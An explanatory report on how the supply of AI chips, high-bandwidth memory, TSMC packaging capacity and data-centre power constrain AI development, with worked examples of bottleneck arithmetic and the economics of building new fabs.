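# How the supply of AI chips limits the pace of AI development

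## What compute is used for and how fast its supply has grown

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. AI companies fill data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips and use their computing power, or compute, to train and run models. Chips and computing time account for 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. Leaders at most of the major companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. Whether that shortage slows AI as a whole, or only determines which company gets ahead, depends on where the chips go and how fast their number grows.

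### What an AI chip does

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers. To produce a word, a computer runs through the list, multiplying and adding. To train the model, it does the same over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the numbers after each batch. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands of them at once. A University of Illinois course compares graphics processors (GPUs), from which many AI chips descend, to a kitchen where one person calls out each step and all the cooks carry it out at the same time, each with different ingredients. Such a kitchen is slow to finish any one dish but makes far more food over an evening.

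A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The H100, designed by the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed on 8-bit numbers is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that speed, one H100 does about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a day, and 10,000 of them do about 5 × 10^25 in a month. Real training runs reach only part of the peak speed because chips are sometimes idle while data reaches them.

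Chips differ greatly in speed, so a plain count of them means little. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents. For each type of chip, it divides the chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

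H100-equivalents measure chips by their specifications, but the useful work chips do can grow at a different rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute measured by chip specifications had grown 2.6 times. H100-equivalents therefore understate how much the supply of compute for running agents has improved.

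### Four uses that compete for the same chips

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses a small part of the compute, though it gets much of the public attention. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The estimate is rough because it combines press reports of OpenAI's total bill with Epoch AI's own calculation of what each released model cost to train. Even if the final runs cost twice as much as estimated, they would make up only about a fifth of the total.

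Most of the remaining $4.5 billion went to experiments and similar research. Before a company commits to a large training run, its researchers test ideas at smaller scale, check that a training recipe still works as models grow, and generate artificial training data. So a company short of chips can usually still find enough for one final run if it is willing to take them from other work, but it may have to give up experiments that would have made the next model better.

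Inference means running a finished model. AI companies do this for customers, who include ChatGPT's roughly one billion users and businesses that build on such models. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, with a larger share for research the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, devoted a larger share to research than OpenAI did in 2025. Epoch AI estimated its compute costs that year at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference.

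The fourth use is inference inside the laboratory, where a company's own staff run its models to write code, analyse results or produce training data. It is hard to measure because published breakdowns list research and inference separately, and internal use can fall under either. It is also growing fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about once a month. Chips used this way help to develop the next model, as chips running experiments do, although from outside the first task looks like inference and the second like training.

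Companies can move many, but not all, of their chips between these uses. For instance, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on computers that OpenAI probably cannot redirect to research. This is one reason Epoch AI leaves those computers out of OpenAI's total.

### Stock, flow and the binding constraint

The stock of compute is all the AI chips installed at a given time, and the flow is the new chips added in a quarter or a year. AI companies use the stock, but factories control only how many new chips are added to it.

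The binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits total output, so more of any other input would not help. In August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, forecast revenue growth of 70 percent for the company's fiscal year 2028. She said that customers' own forecasts pointed higher and that her figure reflected supply constraints, as SiliconANGLE reported. Production, rather than demand, therefore limited the forecast. The binding constraint can also lie outside the chip industry. If a data centre has no electricity to run new chips, for example, making more of them adds no usable compute.

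### How fast supply has grown

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, capacity doubles every seven months. To calculate this, Epoch AI infers how many chips each large designer sold per quarter from revenue, company disclosures and analysts' reports, converts the sales to H100-equivalents, and fits an exponential trend to the quarterly totals.

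Some of the measured growth is an artefact of the data, because figures for Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei begin only in 2024. In the first quarter of that year, the three made up about a quarter of the compute in the table. Epoch AI judges the effect minimal. The method also doesn't subtract chips that wear out, which matters little while the stock grows this fast, and it counts chips when they are sold, which can be weeks or months before they start running.

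Strictly, 3.3 is the growth rate of the flow of sales over the whole period. It can also be used for the stock because, if sales grow by the same factor each year for several years, the stock eventually grows by that factor too.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the compute sold each quarter had grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and the launch of the H100 raised quarterly sales roughly sixfold. Epoch AI's quarterly table shows Nvidia's sales rising from about 77,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 450,000 a year later. It shows the combined sales of all five designers rising from about 0.92 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further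 slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, enter the data.

Better chips account for much of this growth. Nvidia sold roughly a million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and again in the third quarter of 2025, but their total compute nearly tripled, mainly because each newer Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s.

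A slower flow takes time to show in the stock. In any year, the stock grows by a factor of

1 + (compute added during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year).

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that this stock had tripled during the year. That implies about 6.7 million at the start of the year and 13.3 million added during it. The table, which is arithmetic and not a forecast, extends these numbers under two assumptions: that yearly additions grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, or that they stop growing.

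| Year | Added, growing 2.5× a year (millions) | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth of stock | Stock if additions stay at 13.3 million a year | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0× | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33.3 | 53 | 2.7× | 33 | 1.7× |
| 2027 | 83.3 | 137 | 2.6× | 47 | 1.4× |
| 2028 | 208.3 | 345 | 2.5× | 60 | 1.3× |

In the first case, additions grow 2.5 times a year from the start, but growth in the total stock slows to that rate only in the third year. In the second case, factory output does not grow, and AI companies still have two-thirds more compute after twelve months. A bad year for chip production is therefore easy to miss in the total amount of compute, but it also leaves the stock smaller in later years than it would otherwise have been.

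### The frontier laboratories' share

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) together used only about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The three had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents in total. The range is wide mostly because the amount of compute in operation worldwide depends on how long chips take to go from sale to operation. If they take one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year, and if they take two, about 12 million.

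Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the compute each company uses, whether the company owns or rents the chips. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted the 2025 figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave 1.6 million. The estimate for Anthropic, 1.2 million, is less reliable because it relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI guessed at Anthropic's capacity, though it is consistent with the known size of Anthropic's largest data centres.

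Compute use at Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory is even harder to estimate, because their parent companies do not publish how they divide their chips. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.6 million for DeepMind (range 1.0 to 2.5 million) and 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory. The five best-equipped laboratories, including these two, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest is used to rank social media posts and advertisements, run smaller companies' models, generate images and video, and support research in fields such as biology and robotics.

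This lets the leading laboratories increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so other users' share fell. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which two companies hold 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 percent within five. If the total grew only 2.5 times a year and the two companies kept up their pace, their share would double in about a year and a half. The leading laboratories can therefore maintain their growth for a while when world growth slows, but they will sooner reach the point where they can't increase their share any further.

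Once the headroom is gone, the leading companies can grow no faster than total supply. For them to keep quadrupling after that, Epoch AI calculates that the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop then, since the stock would keep growing, chips would keep improving and researchers could keep training new models with the compute they had. The companies were still competing for a larger share in November 2026, when Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI.

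### What counts as a brake

A chip shortage limits the pace of AI development if AI would have progressed faster with more chips. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened with more chips, and growth rates alone cannot show it. Compute has grown 2.5 times a year since 2023, which is very fast by the standards of almost any industry, but a shortage may still be slowing AI if more chips would have produced better models sooner. Compute grew sixfold in 2023, but that was a one-off surge, so the slower growth since then doesn't prove that a shortage is limiting AI either.

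A high price alone does not show that the supply of chips is limiting AI progress. The price of an hour on a GPU rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic's and OpenAI's demand for compute the most likely cause. Around the same time, a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that demand for inference was growing much faster than supply. Both findings are good evidence that some buyers would use more chips. But prices also rise when supply is growing as fast as ever and demand is growing faster, and the buyers who drop out may have wanted the chips for uses that don't affect AI progress.

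A customer's waiting time is an even weaker sign. A company that waits six months for its order loses that time, but the factories are meanwhile making chips for customers ahead of it in the queue. If those customers use the chips for equally good research, the field as a whole loses nothing from the order of the queue.

When an AI company gains compute from a rival, the world's total supply does not change. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Such a transfer can still alter the pace of AI development, since one laboratory may get more out of the same chips than another. Moving chips from ranking advertisements to testing research ideas may also speed up development, even while total supply is short.

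## Which part of an AI chip limits how many can be made

Making an AI chip requires logic dies, which are the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the dies. It also requires space on a packaging line that joins the dies and memory into a working chip. A handful of companies control all three inputs. The input in shortest supply limits how many chips can be made, and that input has changed several times since 2023.

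### From wafer to finished chip

Most AI chips begin at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures chips designed by other firms and makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips. TSMC builds circuits on 300-millimetre silicon discs called wafers, each of which holds dozens of large dies. It runs several generations of its manufacturing process at once, and newer generations have smaller numbers in their names. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of the 5-nanometre generation, while Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPU v7 use the 3-nanometre generation. Some dies on every wafer are faulty. The share that works, called the yield, is typically 50 to 85 percent for these processes and falls as dies get bigger.

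Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They etch tiny vertical channels through dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, fill the channels with copper, and stack eight or twelve of the dies. Each gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stacking also requires bonding machines, which SK Hynix buys almost entirely from one supplier, Hanmi. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, judges that these machines limit SK Hynix's HBM output at least as much as its supply of DRAM wafers does.

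The dies and the memory then go to TSMC's packaging plants. TSMC uses a process called CoWoS to mount them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than a circuit board can carry. If the finished package fails its test, the dies and memory inside it are lost too.

After a logic wafer is finished, testing it and cutting it up takes one to four weeks. Packaging, assembly and final testing take about eight more. In its main dataset, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold and that the memory goes in about eight weeks before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts logic production earlier, at about 16 weeks before shipment. The ten-week figure leaves out the time TSMC spends making the wafer. A packaging shortage in one quarter therefore mostly reduces chip sales in the next quarter.

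### Output as a minimum

Since every chip needs all the inputs, the number of chips that factories can make is

min(good logic dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip, packaging slots ÷ slots per chip).

For example, Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, contains two dies of about 800 square millimetres each and 192 gigabytes of HBM, according to Epoch AI. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, and at Epoch AI's central yield estimate of 60 percent, 36 of them work. In Epoch AI's model, between 65 and 95 percent of packages pass their final test. At 80 percent, making 100 finished chips takes the parts for 125, so each finished chip needs 2.5 good dies and 240 gigabytes of memory.

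Packaging adds about $1,100 to the cost of a B200, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, and a packaging wafer of the type the B200 uses costs about $17,000. That works out to roughly 15 finished chips per wafer. The monthly supplies in the table are made-up round numbers.

| Input | Monthly supply | Needed per finished B200 | Enough for |
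|---|---|---|---|
| Good logic dies | 360,000 (from 10,000 wafers) | 2.5 | 144,000 chips |
| HBM | 24 million gigabytes | 240 gigabytes | 100,000 chips |
| Packaging slots that yield a working chip | 120,000 (on 8,000 wafers) | 1 | 120,000 chips |

Output is 100,000 chips, limited by memory. If TSMC raises production to 15,000 logic wafers, it has enough dies for 216,000 chips, but output stays at 100,000. If the memory makers instead raise production by half, they supply enough for 150,000 chips, but output rises only to 120,000 because packaging becomes the limit. Logic would become the limit if die yield were 40 percent, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, because the original 10,000 wafers would then supply only 96,000 chips.

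Surplus parts pile up in practice. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Nvidia had ordered many H100 wafers well before anyone could package them. TSMC stored the nearly finished wafers until packaging capacity became available.

A part's cost is a poor guide to whether it limits how many chips can be made. Logic dies account for less than 15 percent of the B200's manufacturing cost and memory for nearly half, but a lack of either stops production.

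### How much of each input AI chips use

Epoch AI compares the components that four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used in 2024 and 2025 with the amount that factories produced. To estimate the designers' use, it takes its estimates of quarterly chip sales, shifts them back to when the chips were made, and multiplies them by the components each chip needs. It also includes components used in unsold chips, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips that Nvidia had made for China but couldn't sell after new American export rules in April 2025.

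Epoch AI estimates the supply of each part differently. For logic, it divides TSMC's published revenue from each generation by an estimated price of $17,500 to $20,000 per wafer, then scales up the result to include TSMC's smaller competitors. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI draws straight lines between analysts' year-end estimates. It measures HBM supply in dollars by dividing a manufacturer's HBM revenue by its estimated market share.

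Other analysts' estimates are mostly similar to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's count of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 is 4 to 13 percent above SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. Their estimates for Google's chips in 2025 differ more, at 81,000 and 96,000 wafers. The agreement is reassuring, though analysts draw on many of the same company reports. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones, which depend heavily on assumptions about when each part was used.

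By these estimates, the four designers used 98 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the next. Their share of the world's HBM was about two-thirds throughout 2024 and reached 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Their share of advanced logic wafers was far smaller, although Epoch AI's publications differ on the exact figure:

- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11 percent for 2024 and 2025.
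- The separate Epoch AI analysis gives about 12 percent for chips produced in 2025, which it matches to wafers made between roughly September 2024 and August 2025. It puts the four designers' share of both packaging and HBM above 90 percent.
- The methodology behind the dataset gives about 7 percent for 2024 and 10 percent for 2025, with 87 percent of packaging and 90 percent of HBM in 2025.

Different assumptions about production times and unsold stock probably explain much of the gap. In all three versions, AI chips used only a small part of the advanced logic supply.

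Because that share was small, logic limited AI chip production less than packaging did. Makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment use the same advanced wafers, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers combined. An AI company that wanted more could outbid these customers. The four designers used a tenth of the supply, so they could have doubled their use by taking another tenth from everyone else. But they already used nearly all the packaging capacity, and to get more they had to wait for TSMC to install it.

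A small share does not prove that wafers were easy to get, since other customers could have been unwilling to give any up. But there is direct evidence of spare capacity in some periods. Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC's 5-nanometre lines ran below 70 percent of capacity in mid-2023 because sales of phones and PCs were weak. CNAS estimates that TSMC used around 70 percent of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025.

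### How the bottleneck has moved

Packaging was the main limit in 2023. After ChatGPT's release, orders for AI chips rose faster than TSMC had planned for, and it could process only 13,000 to 16,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2023. Patel and colleagues wrote that HBM was also in limited supply, but that packaging was the bottleneck.

TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024, but packaging ran short again at the end of the year, partly because of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Their interposers were larger than those of earlier chips, as the market researcher TrendForce had predicted, so fewer fitted on each wafer. Nvidia had also moved to a more complex version of CoWoS, which at first produced more faulty packages.

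Capacity then grew quickly, and the four designers' share of it fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. The older version of CoWoS had spare capacity by the middle of the year, but the version Blackwell needs remained in short supply.

Memory had become the harder limit by the second half of 2025. Nvidia's B300, which made up most of its unit sales by the end of the year, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on the H100, so the same supply of memory is enough for less than a third as many chips. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled, from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the total HBM market only doubled. American limits on HBM sales to China left more for American chip designers, who used that up as well.

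Logic wafers joined memory as a limit on AI chip production around the start of 2026. The newest AI chips had moved to the 3-nanometre process, where they compete for capacity with one another and with phone chips. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand for advanced wafers was about three times what the company could make. CNAS reports that the 3-nanometre lines have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. SemiAnalysis, cited by IFP, estimates that AI chips will use about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, which would leave little to take from other customers. These shares are not comparable with Epoch AI's 10 to 12 percent, which also counts the larger 5-nanometre supply.

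### Disagreements about 2026

Analysts agree that chips were scarce in 2026 but rank the causes differently. In May, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years. CNAS said that month that logic wafers and memory were already among the tightest constraints, and quoted SemiAnalysis's description of packaging as "tight but easing". IFP had concluded in March that memory, logic and packaging were all severely short.

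The trade press continued to report a packaging shortage after that. In July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026), published in the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES, reported that both advanced wafers and CoWoS were in short supply. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that both were still short, as were wafers of the newer 2-nanometre generation. Packaging also seems to have limited at least one large buyer. CNAS notes that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because the company could not get enough CoWoS capacity.

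Some of these readings can be true at the same time. Companies order wafers, memory and packaging in roughly the proportions their chips need, so when demand is far above supply, all the factories can be full at once. Output then rises only if every input grows, and full order books don't show which input would run out first. The limit also differs between chips. A shortage of 3-nanometre wafers holds back Rubin but not Blackwell, at least until TSMC converts older lines to the newer process. TSMC says it can make such conversions because its advanced generations share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, but each conversion reduces the supply of older wafers.

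3-nanometre wafers and memory appear to have been the inputs in shortest supply overall in 2026, with packaging close behind. This conclusion relies more on company statements and analysts' reports than the account of 2024 and 2025 does, because Epoch AI's component data stops at the end of 2025.

### Capacity figures and plans

TSMC's packaging capacity has grown the most:

| End of year | Packaging wafers a month | Source |
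|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Analysts' figures used by Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Analysts' figures used by Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Analysts' figures used by Epoch AI |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | Analysts' figures used by Epoch AI |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–130,000 | Morgan Stanley |

In November 2025, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from 100,000 wafers a month because it expected TSMC to expand packaging in step with 3-nanometre production, according to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025). Nvidia's orders fit this higher forecast better. IFP reports that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 packaging wafers for 2026, which would be about four-fifths of the year's total if capacity rose steadily to 100,000 a month, or about 70 percent if it rose to 125,000. The second share is closer to Nvidia's 59 percent in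 2025. For 2027, Morgan Stanley expects 160,000 to 170,000 wafers a month, according to Longport's *Morgan Stanley*, a summary of the bank's research.

The planned growth in 3-nanometre wafers is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025, or about 133,000 a month. IFP cites plans for 140,000 to 200,000 a month by the end of 2026. Even the top of that range is only about 50% more than TSMC made at the end of 2025, when Wei described demand as three times supply. In April 2026, Wei said supply would not meet demand until 2027.

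Samsung plans to raise its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity by nearly half, to around 250,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2026. Samsung has about a fifth of the market, so this adds roughly 10 percent to the world's supply, and most of the new capacity will go to the next generation, HBM4. SK Hynix and Micron are building new HBM factories, but neither expects mass production there before 2027.

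TSMC is also expanding in the United States. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment there by $100 billion, to $265 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. The plans for its Arizona site include six logic factories and two packaging plants. The same article, dated 4 December 2026, includes an unattributed forecast that the supply of wafers and packaging will stay tight through 2027 and 2028. New factories take years to build, so the Arizona plans matter more for the end of the decade than for the present shortage.

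### Optical parts and circuit boards

A finished chip also needs parts that connect it to thousands of others. In March 2026, Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPUs and sells networking chips, warned of shortages of both wafers and connecting parts. Reuters' *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck* (2026) reported that Natarajan Ramachandran, a product marketing director at Broadcom, said TSMC was reaching its limits. Until a few years earlier, Ramachandran would have called TSMC's capacity "infinite". Ramachandran said that TSMC would keep adding capacity into 2027, but that the shortage had choked the supply chain in 2026.

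Ramachandran also named lasers and printed circuit boards. The lasers go into optical transceivers, which send data between computers as light. Taiwan News reported that delivery times for some of the circuit boards in these transceivers had grown from about six weeks to as much as six months. In December, EconoTimes still listed optical parts and circuit boards among Broadcom's constraints.

The minimum rule should also include these parts, because a large training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's component data omits them, so we cannot use it to tell how often they, rather than the chips, delayed a new data centre.

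### Electricity and data centres as the rival limit

CNAS concludes that power for data centres was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production became the limit in 2026. Microsoft still described energy as its main concern in late 2025. OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their own limit had shifted from power to chips, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it "goes back and forth" between the two.

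This and Epoch AI's finding that packaging and then memory were nearly used up in the same two years can both be right, because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the factories could make, while CNAS relies largely on what companies said was holding them back. A company without enough electricity is limited by power even when the chip factories are full, because it couldn't use more chips if it got them. If another company with spare power takes those chips, total compute still grows as fast as the factories allow. Power limits the whole field only if chips sit unused or companies order fewer than the factories could make.

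There is little evidence of idle chips. Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI attributes this stock to plans to sell them in China once exports were approved. OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled their power use during 2025, so a lack of power did not stop every large laboratory from growing. The evidence that power was the main limit in 2024 and 2025 is therefore stronger for individual companies than for the world's total compute.

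Opinions on the main bottleneck still differed in 2026. Wei said at one point that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". In June, however, he described bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported. Morgan Stanley's analysts pointed to HBM and to substrates, the bases on which finished packages sit, and ruled out power as the limit on demand for chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named capital as the biggest constraint the company would face, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*.

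The two shortages can also worsen each other. A company that expects to run out of electricity orders fewer chips, as CNAS points out, and chipmakers then have less reason to expand. Some of the chip shortage of 2026 may therefore result from the power shortages of the previous two years.

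## Why chipmakers add capacity slowly

Prices for some types of DRAM rose more than 600 percent in 2025, according to CNAS, yet memory makers could not quickly produce much more of it. They had money to invest. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Ganglani (2026) reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. It planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on new capacity that year.

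A high price leads to more chips only after a manufacturer has decided to build a factory, built it and brought it to full production. That takes years, and demand may have fallen by the time the factory opens. Manufacturers therefore tend to build less capacity than their customers ask for.

### Building and equipping a factory

TSMC needs two to three years to build a chip factory, or fab, and another one to two years to raise the fab's output, Wei said on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). CNAS estimates that construction takes two to four years, and sometimes longer. Developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity for it and reaching high-volume production together take five to seven years, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

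Money spent today therefore does little to ease the present shortage. In January 2026, TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Wei said this would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The investment was meant to raise output in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC mostly has to get more wafers out of its existing factories.

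Clean rooms are a main cause of the delay. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so fabs need rooms with extremely clean air, and these take years to build. After finishing the building, the chipmaker still has to install the machines. TSMC had completed construction of its second Arizona fab by January 2026 but did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027.

New packaging plants are also slow to bring into production. SK Hynix plans to start using the clean room of its HBM packaging plant in Indiana in the second half of 2028 and to reach volume production in the third quarter of 2029, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). Adding lines to an existing building is faster, which probably helps explain how TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024.

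Delivery times for equipment had stretched to eight months by October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, which cites TrendForce. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and it too needs time to expand. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced more capacity for 2028. TSMC said it orders tools well in advance and foresaw no bottleneck in its plans. Eight months is short compared with the time it takes to build a fab, so late equipment matters most to a manufacturer that already has an empty clean room.

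### The cost of an idle factory

Suppose a factory costs $10 billion and its owner writes off that cost over five years, at $2 billion a year. When full, it sells $7.5 billion of wafers a year and spends $1 billion on materials, staff and power. Its yearly profit is then

7.5 − 1 − 2 = $4.5 billion.

If demand falls and the factory stands idle, it loses $2 billion a year. These figures are invented, but the proportions are close to TSMC's. In 2025, TSMC had revenue of $122 billion and a gross margin of 60 percent, after investing $167 billion over five years.

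If p is the probability that demand will fill the factory, its expected yearly profit in billions of dollars is

4.5p − 2(1 − p).

This is positive whenever p is above about 31 percent. By this simple calculation, the owner should build above that threshold even if the fab will probably stand idle, because the profit lost by not building is more than twice the cost of an empty fab.

However, a chipmaker that doesn't build may not lose all of the profit, because customers with no other supplier have to wait. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in each part of the AI supply chain by summing the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 and HBM 4,174. Wei says moving to another chip manufacturer takes about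 five years.

Spare capacity can also lower the prices that a manufacturer gets at its other factories. This is a particular danger in memory, where the three producers sell similar products. Suppose that half the profit from an unbuilt factory would arrive later anyway, and that a glut would cost its owner another $2 billion a year in lower prices. The expected gain from building is now

2.25p − 4(1 − p),

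which is positive only if p is above 64 percent.

The table shows the results of both formulas for a manufacturer whose customers ask for enough chips to use the full capacity of five new factories. The manufacturer is less sure of using the full capacity of each additional factory.

| Factory | Chance that demand fills it | Expected yearly gain, simple case ($ billion) | Expected yearly gain if customers wait and a glut lowers prices ($ billion) |
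|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Second | 70% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | 50% | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fourth | 30% | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Fifth | 10% | −1.4 | −3.4 |

The manufacturer builds three factories in the simple case and two in the other. It builds fewer than five in both cases because it doubts that its customers will need everything they ask for.

In July 2026, Wei said that every customer tells TSMC the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three AI companies each expect to win half the market, together they will honestly order 50 percent more chips than the market needs. TSMC therefore checks how its customers' data centres are progressing to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

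When an analyst asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous" about it and that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. But he had spent months talking with cloud companies about their finances and their use of AI, and had concluded that the demand was real.

Today's very high memory profits strengthen the case for building factories. SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which makes the cost of an idle factory look small. But those margins come from the shortage, and a factory started now will sell its chips after competitors have opened new factories too. Long-term contracts reduce the risk of building. They cover more than half of SK Hynix's 2027 and 2028 capacity, and some customers help pay for new factories.

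### Double ordering and earlier gluts

Chipmakers have recently seen demand that turned out to be inflated. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, makers of cars and consumer electronics expected a slump and cancelled chip orders. Chip manufacturers gave the capacity to other customers, so when the economy recovered, the carmakers couldn't get enough chips. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars stood unfinished because they lacked parts that cost a few dollars. CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021.

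Buyers responded by ordering more than they needed. A company that needs 100 chips and expects to receive only half of any order has good reason to order 200. It can also order 100 from each of two suppliers and cancel the slower order. Either way, chipmakers receive orders for twice as many chips as the company needs. They expanded to meet these orders and were left with idle factories and large losses.

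AI companies could be padding their orders in the same way. AI chips have not sat idle so far, which suggests that the companies use what they receive, but they may not want everything they have ordered for 2028.

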